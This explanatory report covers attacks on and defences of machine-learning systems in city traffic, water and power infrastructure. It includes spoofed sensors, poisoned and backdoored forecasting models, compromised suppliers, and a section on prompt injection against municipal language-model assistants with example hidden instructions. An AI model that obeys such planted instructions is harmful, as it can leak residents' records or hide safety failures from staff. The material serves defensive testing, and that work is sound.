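In Jinan, six of the eight attacks made the learned controller perform worse than fixed timing, and in Hangzhou all eight did. Strong random noise was sometimes as harmful as carefully chosen errors, so a badly faulty sensor may cause as much delay as a skilled attacker. The point at which fixed timing becomes the better choice varies between places and depends on how well engineers have set the fixed plan.

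The recovery program doesn't detect attacks, so something else must first flag the data as suspect. In Jinan, an older defence sometimes worked better when a different controller was used. Li and colleagues also connected their system to radars and a commercial signal controller at a real junction. In just over nine hours, it delivered a decision in 99.79 per cent of its one-second cycles and never recommended a stage outside the permitted plan. They timed the recovery program separately, at about 28 milliseconds per decision. The trial shows that the program could be fast enough for roadside use, but it doesn't show whether the program can withstand an attack there.

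### False traffic jams and route guidance

Traffic forecasts influence signal timings and the routes that navigation services recommend. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, Zhang (2026) tested five forecasting models on recorded data from Californian roads. Earlier studies had often let the attacker alter many sensors and had measured the average error across the network. Zhang's attacker instead altered sensors on and next to one short stretch of road and made the false readings look like ordinary congestion.

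In one example, traffic was moving at 68 miles per hour and the attacker lowered the reported speed to 59. An undefended model then forecast 31 miles per hour. On a five-mile stretch, that would raise the predicted travel time from 4.4 to 9.7 minutes, enough to send drivers onto other routes. The average error across the network barely changed, so an operator who watched only the average would probably miss the attack.

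Adversarial training helped only when it included the right kind of attack. Without a defence, one model's error on the targeted road was 41.1 miles per hour. Training against small, unrestricted changes to the readings lowered it only to 39.7, while training against false congestion lowered it to 14.3. A detector that compared each sensor with its neighbours lowered the error to 11.9, and it improved on training alone in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset.

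The detector raised no alarms on the slowest quarter of genuine readings, which is encouraging, but a sudden crash could still trigger a false alarm. None of these tests altered a real road sensor, and most gave the attacker full knowledge of the model.

Navigation services also use location reports from drivers' phones, which are easier to falsify than readings from road sensors. In a 2020 demonstration that Zhang cites, the artist Simon Weckert created a false traffic jam on Google Maps by pulling 99 smartphones along streets in Berlin in a handcart. The service therefore received reports from many devices moving at walking pace.

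If ten cars travel along a one-kilometre street at 30 kilometres per hour while 99 phones move along it at 4, a service that averaged the 109 speeds would get 6.4 kilometres per hour. The predicted travel time would rise from 2 minutes to 9.4, and a four-minute detour would look faster. Google's method is more complicated, but the demonstration shows that it could be fooled at the time. The demonstration did not measure how many drivers changed their route.

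A city can check for false traffic jams by comparing phone data with its own detectors. If 109 devices seem to pass along a street but the loop detector in the road counts ten vehicles, the jam is probably false. The check matters most where software acts on phone data directly. A brief false jam should have little effect in Boston, where the city's engineers implement Google's recommended signal timings themselves.

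### Blinding a camera with light

Besides stealing a camera's images for information, an attacker can change traffic signals by preventing the camera from capturing usable images. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) studied how pulsed light affects cameras that combine several exposures into each picture. A short exposure captures the bright parts of a scene, and a long one captures the dark parts. If a light flashes during or between the exposures, they no longer match, and the combined picture may be too dark, too bright or low in contrast.

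The researchers tested seven cameras in a dim room with the light 2 metres away. Half of a phone's frames came out at least 80 per cent darker than under steady light of similar strength, as did about a third of a home security camera's. No more than 1 per cent of frames from any of the other five were that dark in that comparison, although several of these cameras produced overbright pictures or lost contrast. One camera that didn't combine exposures also produced many dark frames, so turning off exposure combining might not solve the problem.

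An eighth camera, part of a driver-assistance system, was in a parked car 3 metres from the light. A traffic cone appeared at least 50 per cent darker in 23 per cent of the frames analysed. The system's display normally marked the path ahead as clear or blocked, but during the attack it showed neither. The researchers did not test whether the car would have braked.

The effect weakened quickly with distance and background light. On the phone, it fell by about 80 per cent when the light moved from 2 to 8 metres away. Room lighting of 27 lux, roughly the level on a well-lit street, reduced it by about 90 per cent compared with darkness. In a computer simulation, the attack had little effect by day or beyond about 10 metres.

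None of the cameras was a roadside traffic camera. A camera on a lamppost would typically be higher up and further from an attacker, and street lighting would help protect it. The study is a reason to test junction cameras at night, but it does not show that they are easy to blind. Domeke and colleagues also tried software that discards any exposure that doesn't match the others. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night scenes, but they only ever corrupted one particular exposure.

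A city usually can't change how its cameras combine exposures, but it can test what they report when the view is blocked, just by covering the lens. The camera should report that it has no usable picture, not that nobody is waiting. The signal controller can then give every approach and pedestrian crossing a regular turn until the picture returns. The same fallback also helps in fog, dirt and low sun.

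### Water and emergency services

The attacks on water utilities described earlier show that intruders can reach the equipment, but they don't show how often anyone misleads a model that runs it.

A tester can still work out what a false input would do. Suppose the example city has a water tank that holds 1,000 cubic metres for each metre of depth, and customers use 500 cubic metres an hour. A learned scheduler waits for cheap electricity and starts the pumps only when the depth falls to 1 metre. If the true depth is already 1 metre but the sensor reports 3, and the false reading falls at the normal rate, the scheduler will wait four hours to start the pumps, but the tank will be empty after two hours.

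A float switch that starts the pumps at a low level would prevent this, much as a conflict monitor prevents conflicting green lights. The switch must work independently of the main controller, since an intruder may have changed that controller's program. The tester should check that the switch still starts the pumps when the controller is off.

The traffic studies give only indirect evidence about emergency services, because neither Chen and colleagues nor Saleh and colleagues included emergency vehicles. An ambulance in the queue that Chen and colleagues simulated could lose several minutes. Many cities give emergency vehicles priority at signals, which could shorten the delay but may not help if stationary cars fill every lane. False priority requests could also cause delays.

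A learned model might also predict where emergency calls will come from and suggest where ambulances should wait. False calls could draw ambulances away from another district, just as fake queues take green time from other roads. This risk is inferred from the traffic results, not from a test of dispatch software. An ambulance service that uses such a model could test it by replaying old calls with false ones added and measuring how much longer callers would wait in the district left with fewer ambulances. The test should also check that dispatchers can overrule the model's suggestions.

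### A test plan for one junction

The example city can test a learned controller without putting drivers at risk by simulating one junction from its own traffic counts. The simulation should cover a quiet hour, a peak hour and an hour with a blocked lane. For each, the tester runs the learned controller and the fixed plan on the same traffic, first with genuine data and then with false data. Each test needs several runs with different random arrivals, because a chance cluster of cars can distort a single result; Saleh and colleagues used eight runs.

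| Input | What to falsify | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Queue reports | 5, 10, 15 and 20 extra vehicles per lane on one approach | Longer waits on the other approaches |
| Vehicle messages | One late arrival, or one stopped car far from the junction | Green time for an empty lane |
| Camera detections | Missing cyclists and pedestrians; no picture for 1, 5 and 15 minutes | Road users who never get a green light |
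| Road loops | Stuck on, stuck off, or sending invalid values | A movement that never gets its turn; a software crash |
| Traffic forecasts | Speeds on one road lowered gradually by 10 miles per hour | Timings that favour the wrong road |

Ready-made tools may save work in testing vehicle messages. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes a simulation framework that includes 76 adjustable attacks and traces how false messages affect the movements of the vehicles that receive them.

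The tester should record the average wait for the whole junction and for each approach, because an attack may speed up one road at the expense of the others. The tester should also record the longest wait and the wait for pedestrians and cyclists. Queue lengths show whether cars would block a turning lane or the next junction. A simulated ambulance on each approach shows how long an emergency vehicle would take to get through. These measures must come from the simulation's true vehicle positions, not from the data the controller receives.

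The same results help set the point at which fixed timing should take over. Suppose the peak-hour simulation gives these average waits:

| Extra vehicles reported per lane | Whole junction | Worst approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 s | 22 s |
| 5 | 26 s | 30 s |
| 10 | 33 s | 42 s |
| 15 | 41 s | 58 s |
| Fixed timing, for comparison | 35 s | 40 s |

The learned controller becomes worse than fixed timing at about 11 false vehicles per lane for the whole junction, and at about nine for the worst-affected approach road. Both figures are linear interpolations between neighbouring results. The city should use the lower figure so that no single road bears most of the delay.

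In live operation, nobody knows how many reported vehicles are false, so the controller needs a second source. Loop detectors at the start and end of a lane can count the vehicles that enter and leave, and the difference is the number in the queue. If the camera and the loops normally agree to within three vehicles, a gap of nine for three decisions in a row is a reasonable trigger for switching the controller off. The tester should replay several weeks of ordinary data to see how often this rule would switch it off unnecessarily.

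Some faults should switch the signals to fixed timing regardless of the average wait. Examples are 30 seconds without valid data, a request for a stage outside the permitted plan, and a pedestrian waiting more than two minutes. These numbers are starting points that engineers should adjust for each junction.

At a junction like the one in Cologne, a realistic attack may never make the learned controller worse than fixed timing. It would then be better to ignore reports from the suspect approach and assume its usual queue for that time of day than to switch to fixed timing. The tester should simulate this option too, since the usual queue may be a poor guess when a lane is blocked.

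The last test needs a real cabinet in a workshop, with its conflict monitor and a set of lamps. The tester triggers the change to fixed timing at every point in the signal cycle and checks that each yellow light and pedestrian crossing time runs in full. Gao and Liu's restart fault, in which a green light went straight to red, shows why it matters when the change happens. The tester also forces two conflicting green lights to confirm that the monitor trips.

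When fixed timing takes over from the learned controller at a live junction, the junction should stay on fixed timing until staff have found the cause. If it returned to the learned controller automatically, an attacker could keep making it switch back and forth.

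## Checking training data, suppliers and language-model assistants

The tests so far altered the inputs of finished models. An attacker can also poison the training data or go through the company that supplies the model. Language-model assistants are also vulnerable because an instruction hidden in ordinary text may change what they do.

### Stored readings, labels and automatic retraining

The simplest form of poisoning changes stored readings. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) examines the effect on a standard demand forecaster. If an attacker raises the recorded demand, the refitted model overestimates demand and the operator pays for power nobody needs, while lowering the recorded demand may leave the operator short of power.

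Labels are the answers that people attach to training examples, such as "cyclist" or "empty road" for a camera picture. An attacker who relabels night-time pictures of cyclists as "empty road" teaches the model to miss cyclists at night without altering the pictures. Outside contractors often do the labelling, so the inventory should list them.

Automatic retraining can put a poisoned model into service before anyone looks at it. Suppose the example city refits its forecaster every month and accepts the new version if it accurately predicts recent demand as recorded in the training archive. An attacker has changed the archive so that evenings at 0 °C show 205 MW instead of 250 MW. The poisoned forecaster also predicts 205 MW, so it passes with no error. The acceptance test needs separate records that nobody with access to the training archive can change.

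Robust fitting limits how much a few false records can change a model. Suppose demand on five evenings at 0 °C was 248, 249, 250, 251 and 252 MW, so the average and the median are both 250. If an attacker changes the last figure to 152, the average falls to 230 but the median falls only to 249. The median fails once the attacker controls three of the five records, and robust methods in general need most of the data to be genuine.

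### When tampering looks like ordinary change

Better insulation and more efficient heating make demand less sensitive to cold, so an engineer who sees the forecaster's b fall from 8 MW per degree could attribute the change to them rather than to tampering.

An attacker can exploit this by making a small change to the archive before each monthly retraining. If b falls by 0.25 a month, the forecast at 0 °C drops by 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 MW each time. A rule that rejects any version whose forecast differs from the previous one by more than 5 MW would accept all twelve versions in a year, and the forecast would end up 45 MW too low. The city should also compare each new version with a fixed reference version that is at least a year old.

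That comparison can show a large change but not its cause. To look for the cause, the city can compare the archive with the separately reported meter at its connection to the national grid, since a false fall in demand appears only in the archive. If the two normally differ at random by about 4 MW after correction for losses, a gap of 3.75 MW on one evening could easily be chance. Over 16 cold evenings, the random part of the average shrinks to 4/√16 = 1 MW, so an average gap of 3.75 MW is unlikely to be chance.

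Digital fingerprints can reveal changes to old records. Once the utility has checked a month's bills, it can take a fingerprint of that month's readings and store it on a system that the archive's administrators can't edit. If the readings are later changed, they will no longer match the fingerprint. This method can't detect readings that were already false when they arrived.

### Experiments with hidden triggers

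The altered archive above makes the forecast wrong on every cold evening. A backdoor in a model is harder to find because the model works normally unless a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its inputs. Testing the model on ordinary data may therefore miss the backdoor.

In *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on recorded traffic, weather and electricity data. The two main attacks altered 30 per cent of the data series, with false episodes starting at 3 per cent of the time steps. Even a short false episode affects many training examples, because forecasting models learn from overlapping stretches of history. If a model uses 12 readings to predict the next 12, an altered run of eight readings enters 12 + 12 + 8 − 1 = 31 training examples.

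The researchers measured how often a forecast came closer to the attacker's false future than to the true one, then subtracted the rate for the same model without the trigger. The difference averaged 64 percentage points for one of the main attacks. For another attack, it was 99.8 points in one test on electricity data.

Their defence rests on a weakness that the attacker can't easily remove. To teach a model a false response, the attacker has to put that response in the training data after the trigger, many times. For a model that minimises squared error, the shift in the triggered forecast equals the average change the attacker made to the answers:

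triggered forecast − natural forecast = average false change after the trigger

The attacker can vary the individual changes but must keep their average the same. If the false changes average −40 MW with a standard deviation of 20 MW, 25 of them are enough to estimate the average to within about 20/√25 = 4 MW. Adding more poisoned episodes helps the model learn the false pattern but also gives the defender more evidence.

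Daily routine also produces repetition in the electricity data, where a stretch of clean readings often looked almost the same as the next day's. A search that looked only for repeated patterns would therefore flag normal evenings. The defence compares suspicious episodes with readings from the same time on other days, then replaces the training answers for the suspect series with estimates from the other series. This cut the average effect of the attack from 64 points to about one. The defence also found 351 of 352 altered series when the attacker knew how it worked and could test each poison against it first.

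The method assumes that most series are unaltered and that they predict one another well. The second assumption might fail in a district with an unusual factory. In the main tests, the method found 2,759 altered series but wrongly flagged 124 others, so a utility should have someone check the flagged series before trusting their replacements.

A hidden trigger can do more damage if the attacker designs it around the grid's decisions. Chen, Xie and colleagues (*Mind the Intention*, 2026) simulated this for forecasts of solar power and other distributed energy resources on four small networks. When the operator scheduled generation and batteries using a clean forecaster, costs averaged 1.3 per cent above the lowest possible, compared with 18.5 per cent when the forecaster was backdoored and the trigger was present. On the largest network, the backdoored model's error on ordinary data was only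 about 4 per cent higher than the clean model's.

Two anomaly detectors, which looked for unusual data, were little better than chance at finding the poisoned data. Obioma and colleagues' defence looks for unusual repetition instead, but nobody has reported trying it on this attack. The attacker needs access to the training data and later to the live inputs that carry the trigger, so protecting either one would stop the attack.

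Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, poisoned the training data of models that choose the output of power stations. They changed the demand values in 200 training samples by up to 75 per cent. Staff would probably notice changes that large in a real archive. All three types of model then chose more expensive schedules, and two of them also chose schedules that broke the grid's physical limits. The third never broke the limits, however bad its training data, because it converts every output into one that satisfies them.

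### Training together without pooling readings

Several utilities may want a shared model but be unable or unwilling to put their customers' readings in one place. In federated learning, each site trains the current model on its own data and sends back only the change to the parameters, called an update. A central server combines the updates, giving more weight to sites with more data:

new parameters = old parameters + Σ (nₖ / n) × updateₖ

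Here nₖ is the number of records at site k and n is the total. The server sends out the new version and the process repeats.

Even if the readings stay at home, someone may be able to work them out from the model update. Suppose a site trains the simple forecaster on one evening, when demand was 20 MW above the forecast of 250 MW at 0 °C. With a typical training rule and a step size of 0.001, a rises by 2 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.04 and b rises by 0.04 × 15 = 0.6. Anyone who sees the update can divide 0.6 by 0.04 to get 15, which means 0 °C, and divide 0.04 by 0.002 to get 20, which means demand was 20 MW above the forecast, or 270 MW. Such details are harder to recover from an update based on thousands of evenings, but an update from one home's data can reveal them.

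Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, which one site adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own, so the numbers cancel in the sum. In the table, three equally large sites send their changes to b, and site C is trying to poison the model.

| Site | True update | Random numbers added | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
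| A | +0.1 | +50 − 20 | 30.1 |
| B | +0.2 | −50 + 7 | −42.8 |
| C | −3.9 | +20 − 7 | 9.1 |
| Sum | −3.6 | 0 | −3.6 |

The server gets an average change of −1.2, so b falls from 8 to 6.8. The secrecy that protects A's customers also hides C's update, so the server can't trace the fall to C. With the true updates, it could use their median, +0.1, or cap each one at 0.5 in either direction, which would leave b at about 7.93.

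Researchers have proposed several compromises.

| Compromise | How it works | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of size | Each site proves cryptographically that its hidden update is within the cap | An attacker can still push by the full cap in every round |
| Small groups | The server sees only each group's total and compares the groups | Smaller groups give less privacy, and one attacker can spoil a group |
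| Two servers | Each holds a random-looking half of every update, and together they calculate a robust average | The two operators can recover the updates if they collude |
| Testing the result | The organiser tries each new version on trusted records | The test may not contain the trigger of a backdoor |

The right balance between privacy and inspection depends on whose data the sites hold. Ten utilities that train on city-wide totals have little to hide from one another, so they should let the server inspect their updates. If 100,000 household meters each took part, privacy would matter much more and a single meter would have little influence. It would then make sense to hide the updates and require proof that each one is under a size cap, though the cap must also limit the damage from one attacker who controls thousands of meters.

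### What to require from a supplier

A utility that buys a finished model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to rely on contract terms and tests of the delivered product. The requirements below draw largely on the guidance from CISA and its partner agencies, but add signed files and practical tests.

| Requirement | How the buyer can check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
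| Origin of the model and its data | Ask who trained it, on whose records and under which country's laws | The supplier may not know, or may not tell the truth |
| Signed files | Confirm that the equipment refuses an altered or unsigned file | A signature identifies the publisher, not the quality of the training |
| List of components | Compare the list with the software and radios in a sample device | One sample may differ from later deliveries |
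| Remote access | Record all connections for several weeks; search for undeclared modems | A dormant connection may stay silent |
| Right to disable AI features | Switch them off and run the equipment for a day | The equipment may still need the supplier's cloud |
| Notice of faults | Set a deadline in the contract, including for bad advice from the model | Only faults the supplier notices and admits |

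Suppliers should report more than software flaws. CISA wants them to tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. It also suggests a written policy on whether the supplier may train on the customer's data. A component list matters because attackers can target the software an AI tool depends on, a risk also noted in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026).

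### The Slovak speed cameras

In August 2026, Slovakia's interior ministry was testing a system that detects traffic offences automatically. On 5 August an opposition party warned that the two speed cameras in the trial were probably Russian. The ministry and its supplier, Soitron, initially rejected the claim, according to TASR's *Opposition Again Calls on Interior Minister to Resign Over Radar Cameras* (2026). The ministry then asked NBÚ, the national security authority, to examine the cameras. On 10 August the ministry said it had told Soitron to remove both.

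NBÚ tested a borrowed sample of the camera. NBÚ's official warning, *Varovanie* (2026), lists risks concerning the true origin of the hardware and software. The communication interfaces and the software that processed the measurements did not match the documents. The camera also had preset remote access that its user could not fully inspect or configure. These findings are the firmest because a public authority examined the device and signed the warning.

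The technical details reached the public mostly through journalists. Risky Business' *Slovakia finds Russian backdoor in traffic speed cameras* summarises an NBÚ report, which found that a text message from any Russian phone number on a preset list could open access to the camera and its network. A feature that checks the origin of the camera's basic software at start-up was turned off. According to Politis' *Russian Technology Linked to ‘Cypriot’ Traffic Cameras in Slovakia*, the television channel Markíza counted 12 such numbers and reported an undocumented mobile data module.

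Whether this amounts to a backdoor depends partly on how the word is defined. Paganini (2026), in *Slovakia Warns of Cyber Risks in Road Speed Cameras*, notes that NBÚ did not claim a proven backdoor or active spying in its warning. The mechanism in the technical report fits the usual meaning of the word, a hidden way into a device. But the authorities have announced no evidence that anybody used it or that data went to Russia.

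Politis explains that only two of the cameras were being trialled and that 279 is the size of the ministry's whole programme. Some headlines suggested a much larger scale, and Tom's Hardware's *Slovakia discovers Russian backdoors in 279 new traffic cameras* describes nearly 300 newly installed devices.

In *Cameras could not have been controlled remotely* (2026), Soitron denies that outsiders could have controlled the cameras after 29 May, when it connected them to its internal network. In response to reports that footage was available at a public internet address in March, Soitron says another company was managing the camera then, for certification. The denial is plausible for traffic through Soitron's network, but a mobile data module with a working SIM card could bypass that network, and Soitron does not address this possibility.

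Most of the supplier checks in the table would have helped, even though none of the findings concerned a learned model. The cameras' official certificate, issued on 30 June, named a Cypriot company as the manufacturer. Opening one device and comparing it with its documents revealed far more than the certificate did. The example city should make the same comparison before it signs the order, and repeat it on a random unit from each delivery.

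### Remotely managed solar inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Many manufacturers connect their inverters to a cloud service to collect readings, repair faults and install updates. The same connection may let them change settings or switch the inverter off without a hidden device, because this capability is a documented product feature.

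The dispute is about who should have remote control of rooftop solar systems. Suppose the example city has 20,000 systems of 4 kilowatts each, and one company's cloud manages half of them. Switching those off on a sunny day could remove up to 40 MW at once, as much as the forecast error that would strain the city's reserve. The company could do this, and so could anyone who stole its administrator account.

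There is less public evidence for hidden access. Reuters reported in May 2025 that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. Its anonymous sources did not name the manufacturers. Leaving a radio off the component list is a serious breach, but the radio might be there for maintenance, and Reuters did not establish that anyone had used one for sabotage.

Some governments act on a supplier's capability to interfere without waiting for proof of misuse. Lithuania passed a law in 2024 to block Chinese remote control of larger solar, wind and battery sites. The Czech national cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB (2025), judged it 55 to 70 per cent likely that Chinese authorities had compromised some Chinese networked cameras to some degree. This is an expert estimate, not a count of compromised cameras, but it is more useful to a buyer than an unexplained label such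 as "high risk".

Cutting every connection would stop inverters from getting security updates. The example city would do better with a server controlled by the utility or another local operator. The server would let readings out and signed updates in, install updates on a few hundred inverters at a time, and block commands to switch off whole groups. It would need strong protection, because an attacker who took it over could reach every inverter.

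### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

A language-model assistant receives its operator's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places an instruction in that material, and the model may follow it as if it came from the operator. CISA lists prompt injection among the cybersecurity risks specific to AI.

In the example city, the text could come from many people:

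- A resident's message about a broken street light could contain an instruction to mark other reports as resolved.
- A contractor's work order could tell the assistant to leave a failed safety test out of its summary.
- An intruder who can rename a device could put an instruction in the name, which then appears in every alarm from that device.

Someone who puts malicious instructions in a message doesn't need an account on the assistant that reads it, or any knowledge of the assistant's parameters. The harm depends mainly on what the assistant can do. If it only summarises messages, a successful injection can make it omit or invent information. If it can also search customer records and send email, the same message might make it disclose those records.

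The best-known tests have been on office assistants rather than those used in control rooms. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. The result is relevant to cities because a municipal assistant that reads residents' emails alongside internal files also combines untrusted text with private data. It is little help in estimating how often an attack on a particular grid assistant would work.

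A city therefore has to test its own assistant. The tester can plant harmless instructions in copies of real messages, work orders and alarms, such as an instruction to add a certain word to a summary. The test should cover attached files and every language the residents write in. It should record whether the assistant followed the planted instructions and whether it tried to use a tool the task did not require.

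If a language-model assistant follows none of 100 planted instructions in a test, the true success rate of such attacks could still be about 3 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, an attacker who sends 50 different messages has a roughly 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) that at least one succeeds. Real attackers can also learn from their failures, so this estimate understates the risk.

Filters that search for suspicious wording reduce the number of successful attempts, but limiting the assistant's access is more effective. The assistant that reads residents' messages should be able to fill in only a short form with a category, a street and an urgency level. Ordinary software can then check each field before creating a work order. A separate assistant may search internal files if it never reads text from outsiders. Any remaining action with serious consequences should require a person's approval.

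### Why language models should not make safety decisions

CISA and its partner agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). Their main reason is that a model can produce a plausible but false answer, even without an attacker. For example, an operator who asks whether a breaker is open might get a confident reply that doesn't match any reading.

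The agencies also note that developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same question can produce different answers. A safety function has to respond the same way every time, and engineers need to be able to test that. An assistant that decides which of 200 alarms a day require a shutdown, and is right 99.9 per cent of the time, would still make a mistake every five days on average. A pressure switch or a conflict monitor does a much narrower job, but engineers can test every setting that matters.

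The advice still allows a language-model assistant to find the right page of a manual, draft a maintenance report or group similar complaints from residents. Staff can check each answer against the original document before any equipment moves. The city should give the assistant exported copies of OT data but no login to the control network, so that an invented answer or hidden instruction cannot become a command.

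## Limiting the harm a wrong or compromised model can do

No test covers every attack, so a city also needs a design in which a wrong output does little damage. The measures below are in the order an engineer would consider them, from deciding whether to use a model to planning how to operate without it.

### Deciding whether to use a learned model

In their guidance on AI, CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to check whether an established technology already meets the need. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partners from other countries, calls for a written business case for every new connection to OT. The business case should state the benefit, the acceptable risk, any new dependencies and the senior person accountable for the risk.

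Suppose the example city already has a baseline forecast, a table of expected demand for each hour, type of day and temperature, which an engineer updates once a year. Its error on ordinary days is up to 3 per cent, or 7.5 MW at the 250 MW peak. If a learned forecaster cut that error to 5 MW, the city could hold 2.5 MW less reserve.

NESO estimates that better reserve setting could save 400 MW and £2.5 million a month, which is £6,250 per megawatt. At that rate, the learned forecaster would save the example city about £16,000 a month, and that saving has to pay for the vendor, the extra equipment and the staff who watch the model. The model may be worth more if it does much better than the table on unusual days. Otherwise, a city that can't cover those costs should keep the table.

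### Separating the model from the control network

In April 2026, CISA and four other US agencies and departments published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, guidance on an approach in which no user or device gets access merely because it is inside the network. They write that applying the office version of zero trust wholesale to operational technology (OT) is neither reasonable nor feasible. OT equipment often runs continuously for decades, and a security control that blocks an urgent command can cause an accident.

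The guidance describes segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and restricting traffic between them, as one of the most effective controls. The example city could put the forecaster in one zone, SCADA in another and the traffic signals in a third. An intruder who took over the forecasting server would face another barrier before reaching the breakers. Each zone should also be able to work alone, so the signal cabinets need their own clocks and stored timing plans.

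Segmentation fails if somebody connects two zones for convenience or writes a firewall rule that lets too much through. CISA (2025) and the US Coast Guard searched the network of one infrastructure operator for intruders and found none. They did find weak separation between office and OT systems, and administrator passwords shared across many workstations. The operator also kept too few logs, so finding no intruder is only modest reassurance.

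A tester can check the separation by trying to open a connection from the forecasting server to a substation controller. The attempt should fail and raise an alarm. The tester should repeat the test after every change to the firewall.

### Sending data out without a way back in

The forecasting model needs readings from the control network but doesn't need direct access to it. NCSC recommends copying the control network's data archive to a second archive in a buffer network between the control network and the office. The model reads only the copy. Every connection between the control network and the buffer network starts from the control network, which therefore doesn't have to accept incoming connections that an attacker could exploit.

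An ordinary connection carries replies back to the OT side, even if the OT side opened it. A data diode removes that route with hardware that can pass data in only one direction, so no mistake in the settings can reverse the flow. False readings can still pass through the diode, and it doesn't keep the copied data secret. NCSC warns against installing a second diode in the opposite direction and joining the two with software, which recreates a two-way link.

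The finished forecast still has to reach the control room. The safest way is for a person to read it on a separate screen and type in the figures. If that takes too long, a small program can check the file and accept it only if it contains exactly 96 numbers, one for each quarter of an hour, all between 60 and 300 MW. A file that passes cannot contain a breaker command, but its forecast could still be wrong, such as 210 MW when the city needs 250.

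A traffic-signal model that acts every few seconds can't rely on data copied to another network, so it should run inside the signal zone. Retraining should happen outside the zone, and an engineer should install each new version from a signed file.

### Authenticating readings and commands

The sending device signs a message by using a secret key to calculate a short code from the contents. The receiver checks that the code matches the contents. If an intruder on the cellular network changes a reading from 130 to 120 MW, the code no longer matches and the control room rejects the reading. The message should also contain the time or a running number, because otherwise the intruder could record a genuine reading and resend it later.

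A valid signature proves that a message came from somebody with the device's key, but not that the reading is accurate. If somebody puts a heater beside a thermometer, the thermometer will sign the false temperature and the check will pass. An intruder who controls the device can sign any reading, as with the protected grid meters described earlier, and someone who steals an operator's account can send correctly signed commands.

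Secure versions of common industrial protocols have existed for over two decades, according to a CISA statement quoted by MeriTalk, yet many operators still use versions without basic authentication. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors to find out why. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that upgrading a component can cost as much as the original purchase. Some protection messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that older devices would take too long to sign them.

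CISA recommends signing messages widely and encrypting only where secrecy matters, such as for passwords, because signing leaves the contents readable. Many operators also assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace.

Operators also worried that equipment might discard a safety message if a certificate, the digital document used to verify a device's key, expired unnoticed. In the zero trust guidance, CISA and its partners consider signing generally safer than full encryption in this case, because the receiver can still read a signed message after the certificate expires. Signing helps only if engineers set the receiver to accept the message and raise an alarm. The example city could use that setting for messages that trip breakers during a fault, but reject commands to disconnect a customer if the certificate has expired, since a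 late disconnection does little harm.

### Granting as few rights as possible

Each account should have only the rights its task requires. The forecaster's account can read the copied archive and write one forecast file. The account that retrains the model can produce a new version, but a second person must put it into service. The vendor's engineers can connect only during an agreed maintenance period, through a secured computer that requires a second proof of identity and records the session.

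The US agencies describe permissions for single values inside a controller, so a model that adjusts voltage could be allowed to change its target voltage but not the limits on that target. The model should also have its own name in the logs, as CISA recommends, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of staff.

Strict access rights can be dangerous in an emergency because the only person who holds them may be asleep. The zero trust guidance therefore calls for "break-glass" accounts, which temporarily bypass the normal controls. NCSC wants any attempt to use one to trigger the security team's most serious alarm.

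Giving the forecasting server only the access rights it needs stops an intruder there from opening breakers. The server must still be able to write forecasts, however, so anyone who controls it can write false ones.

### Enforcing operating limits

Operating limits are fixed bounds on what a model's outputs may cause equipment to do, and they are enforced outside the model. In the example city, a small program compares the learned forecast with the baseline table. If they differ by more than the limit, the program moves the learned forecast to the edge of the allowed range.

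The city holds 25 MW of reserve. To keep the lights on during an attack, the limit has to satisfy

baseline error + allowed difference from the baseline ≤ reserve

An 8 per cent limit allows a difference of 20 MW at peak. If the baseline is already 7.5 MW too low, the total error could reach 27.5 MW, which is more than the reserve. A 7 per cent limit allows 17.5 MW, for a total of exactly 25 MW.

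The 7 per cent limit leaves no reserve for other problems. If the city wants to keep 10 MW of the reserve in case a generator fails on the same evening, it can allow a difference of only 7.5 MW, or 3 per cent.

The calculation also assumes an ordinary day. Suppose a district heating plant breaks down and thousands of residents switch on electric heaters. The table lists demand of 225 MW, but the city will need 250 MW. The learned forecaster uses the latest meter totals and correctly predicts 250 MW, but the 7 per cent limit lowers the forecast to 242.5 MW, so the city has to cover the other 7.5 MW from its reserve. With the 8 per cent limit, it would have to cover 5 MW.

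A shortage of power is usually worse than a surplus, because generators can reduce their output. The city could therefore allow the learned forecast to exceed the baseline by up to 15 per cent (37.5 MW) but fall no more than 7 per cent below it. The table compares the three choices, with all limits fixed in megawatts at peak demand.

| Situation | 7% either way | 8% either way | 7% down, 15% up |
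|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, worst shortage an attacker can cause | 25 MW | 27.5 MW | 25 MW |
| Ordinary day, worst surplus an attacker can cause | 25 MW | 27.5 MW | 45 MW |
| Heating failure, correct learned forecast | 7.5 MW short | 5 MW short | No shortage |
| Heating failure, worst shortage an attacker can cause | 42.5 MW | 45 MW | 42.5 MW |

The uneven limit suits this city best. With it, the city will lose money if an attacker pushes the forecast up, and will buy too much power on days when demand is unusually low. None of the three limits protects the city if an attack coincides with the heating failure, because the baseline is then wrong by 25 MW. Staff should buy extra reserve on days they know to be unusual.

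The limit also depends on the baseline being independent of the learned forecaster. If the table and the forecaster get temperatures from the same weather company, one false temperature changes both. The limit's settings need protection too, as the attacks on US controllers showed. The city should store them on a computer that the forecaster's account can't change and regularly compare them with a paper copy.

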